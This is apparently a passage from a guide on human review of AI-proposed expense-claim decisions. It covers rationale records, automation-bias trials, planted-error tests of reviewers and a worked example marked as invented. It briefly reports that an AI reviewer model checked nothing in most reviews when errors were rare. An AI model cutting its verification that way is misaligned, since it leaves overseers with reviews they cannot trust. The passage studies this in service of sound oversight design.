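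It seems safest to show reviewers opposing evidence only when the documents conflict. If the booking confirmation lists 168 euros a night and the bill lists 174, the screen should show both figures beside criterion 2a. If the documents don't conflict, the system shouldn't prompt a model to write a case for each side.

#### The reviewer's own judgment first

In the best trial, having reviewers decide before they saw the system's answer, rather than after, made no significant difference to their scores. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested both orders with 70 clinicians, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when they went first, and 75 per cent using ordinary reference sources. The trial was large enough to detect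 only a gap of about 10 points between the two orders.

The clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also spent slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), though that difference could be due to chance. The trial measured overall scores, and the AI alone did at least as well as the clinicians. Deciding first might be more useful with a weaker system, which would make more errors for clinicians to catch. But deciding first doesn't guarantee better results, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also did so and many still abandoned correct answers.

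In a sample of cases from the trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had gone first. The clinician's diagnoses had evidently influenced the AI's analysis. A rationale record avoids this problem if the system stores it before the reviewer enters anything.

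It is worth asking reviewers for their own judgment on a random sample of expense claims before they see the record, because the employer can then see how often they change a right judgment to match a wrong record. Doing this for every claim is probably not worth the time.

#### The expense claim on screen

For the expense claim, the reviewer's screen could have this order:

1. Was a room at 170 euros or less available nearby? The employee's comment appears here, marked as inconclusive, with a list of the documents searched.
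2. What were the 18 euros of extras? The line from the hotel bill appears beside the question.
3. The three settled findings, each with the price, date or approval it rests on.
4. The proposed decision and what would change it.

### Measuring a review process

Since the evidence for most layouts is thin, an employer should test its own. The usual method is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch:

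1. Collect past claims on which two people agree about the right decision.
2. Plant one error in some of them. Each error should make the proposed decision wrong, so that a reviewer without the record could also catch it.
3. Randomly assign reviewers to two groups. One sees the documents, the policy, the proposed decision and the record. The other sees the same things without the record.
4. Log each reviewer's decision, reason and time. A planted error counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies it.
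5. Have someone who doesn't know the groups grade the answers.
6. Compare the share of errors caught, the share of right decisions wrongly rejected, and the time taken.

*Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of a trial on physicians' use of language models, has a similar structure. The trial randomly divided 50 participants into two groups, and the graders didn't know who was in which. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the comparison as one between AI advice with and without errors. That design measures the harm bad advice does, whereas the employer's test measures whether the record helps people resist it.

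#### Choosing the errors

The planted errors have to include omissions. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the only way to find a legal precedent that the AI missed is to redo its search. Similarly, the rationale record for an expense claim might leave out an email in the file that offers the employee a room at 150 euros.

AI reviewers have the same difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems combined caught 93, and the seven they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The test didn't count false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well. This is why the employer's test needs to include unaltered claims.

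How common errors are can also affect how much a reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of financial drafts, some with one wrong figure, and let it look up a limited number of source figures. The model caught 32 per cent of the errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. But when only 2 per cent of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews. People may behave differently, though it would not be surprising if they also checked less when errors were rare.

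A test in which every fifth claim is wrong will therefore probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch on an ordinary day. The employer can follow it with a slower audit that mixes a few planted errors into normal work over several months. Reviewers should know that such audits happen but not which claims are planted, and the payment system has to block payment of those claims.

#### An invented example

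Suppose 20 reviewers take part, ten with the record and ten without. Each reviews 60 claims that the system proposes to approve. Twelve of the 60 contain a planted error, eight of them false statements and four of them omissions. All the results here are invented:

| Result | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| False statements caught | 40 of 80 (50%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Omissions caught | 26 of 40 (65%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
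| All errors caught | 66 of 120 (55%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Right approvals wrongly rejected | 24 of 480 (5%) | 12 of 480 (2.5%) |
| Average time per claim | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

The record seems to help reviewers. Those who have it catch more errors, reject fewer good claims and take a third less time. But the overall gain of 10 points is uncertain. If every decision were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −2 to 22 points, and differences between reviewers make it wider.

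With the record, reviewers catch 30 percentage points more of the false statements, because each quotation is beside the finding it is supposed to support. But they catch 30 points fewer of the omissions, presumably because they read the quoted passages instead of the whole file. Some of the time they save would have been spent finding omissions, such as the email about the cheaper room.

Whether the record helps overall then depends on how common omissions are in real claims. If x is the share of errors that are omissions, the expected share caught is

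with the record: 0.80 × (1 − x) + 0.35 × x = 0.80 − 0.45x

without the record: 0.50 × (1 − x) + 0.65 × x = 0.50 + 0.15x

The two are equal when x = 0.5. The record increases the share of errors caught if omissions make up less than half of the system's real errors, and reduces it if they make up more. The test can't be used to estimate x, because the employer chose the mix of planted errors. Estimating x requires a sample of real claims that someone has checked from scratch, without looking at the record.

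The results also improve the referral threshold. Replacing the assumed catch rate of 80 per cent with the measured 65 per cent would lower the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.82.

Given these results, the employer should keep the record but try to help reviewers catch the omissions they have started to miss with it. It could show an on-screen list of every document in the file, mark those that no finding cites, and ask the reviewer to open the marked ones before approving. If reviewers in a second test catch 60 per cent of omissions and take five minutes per claim, the extra minute is probably worthwhile.
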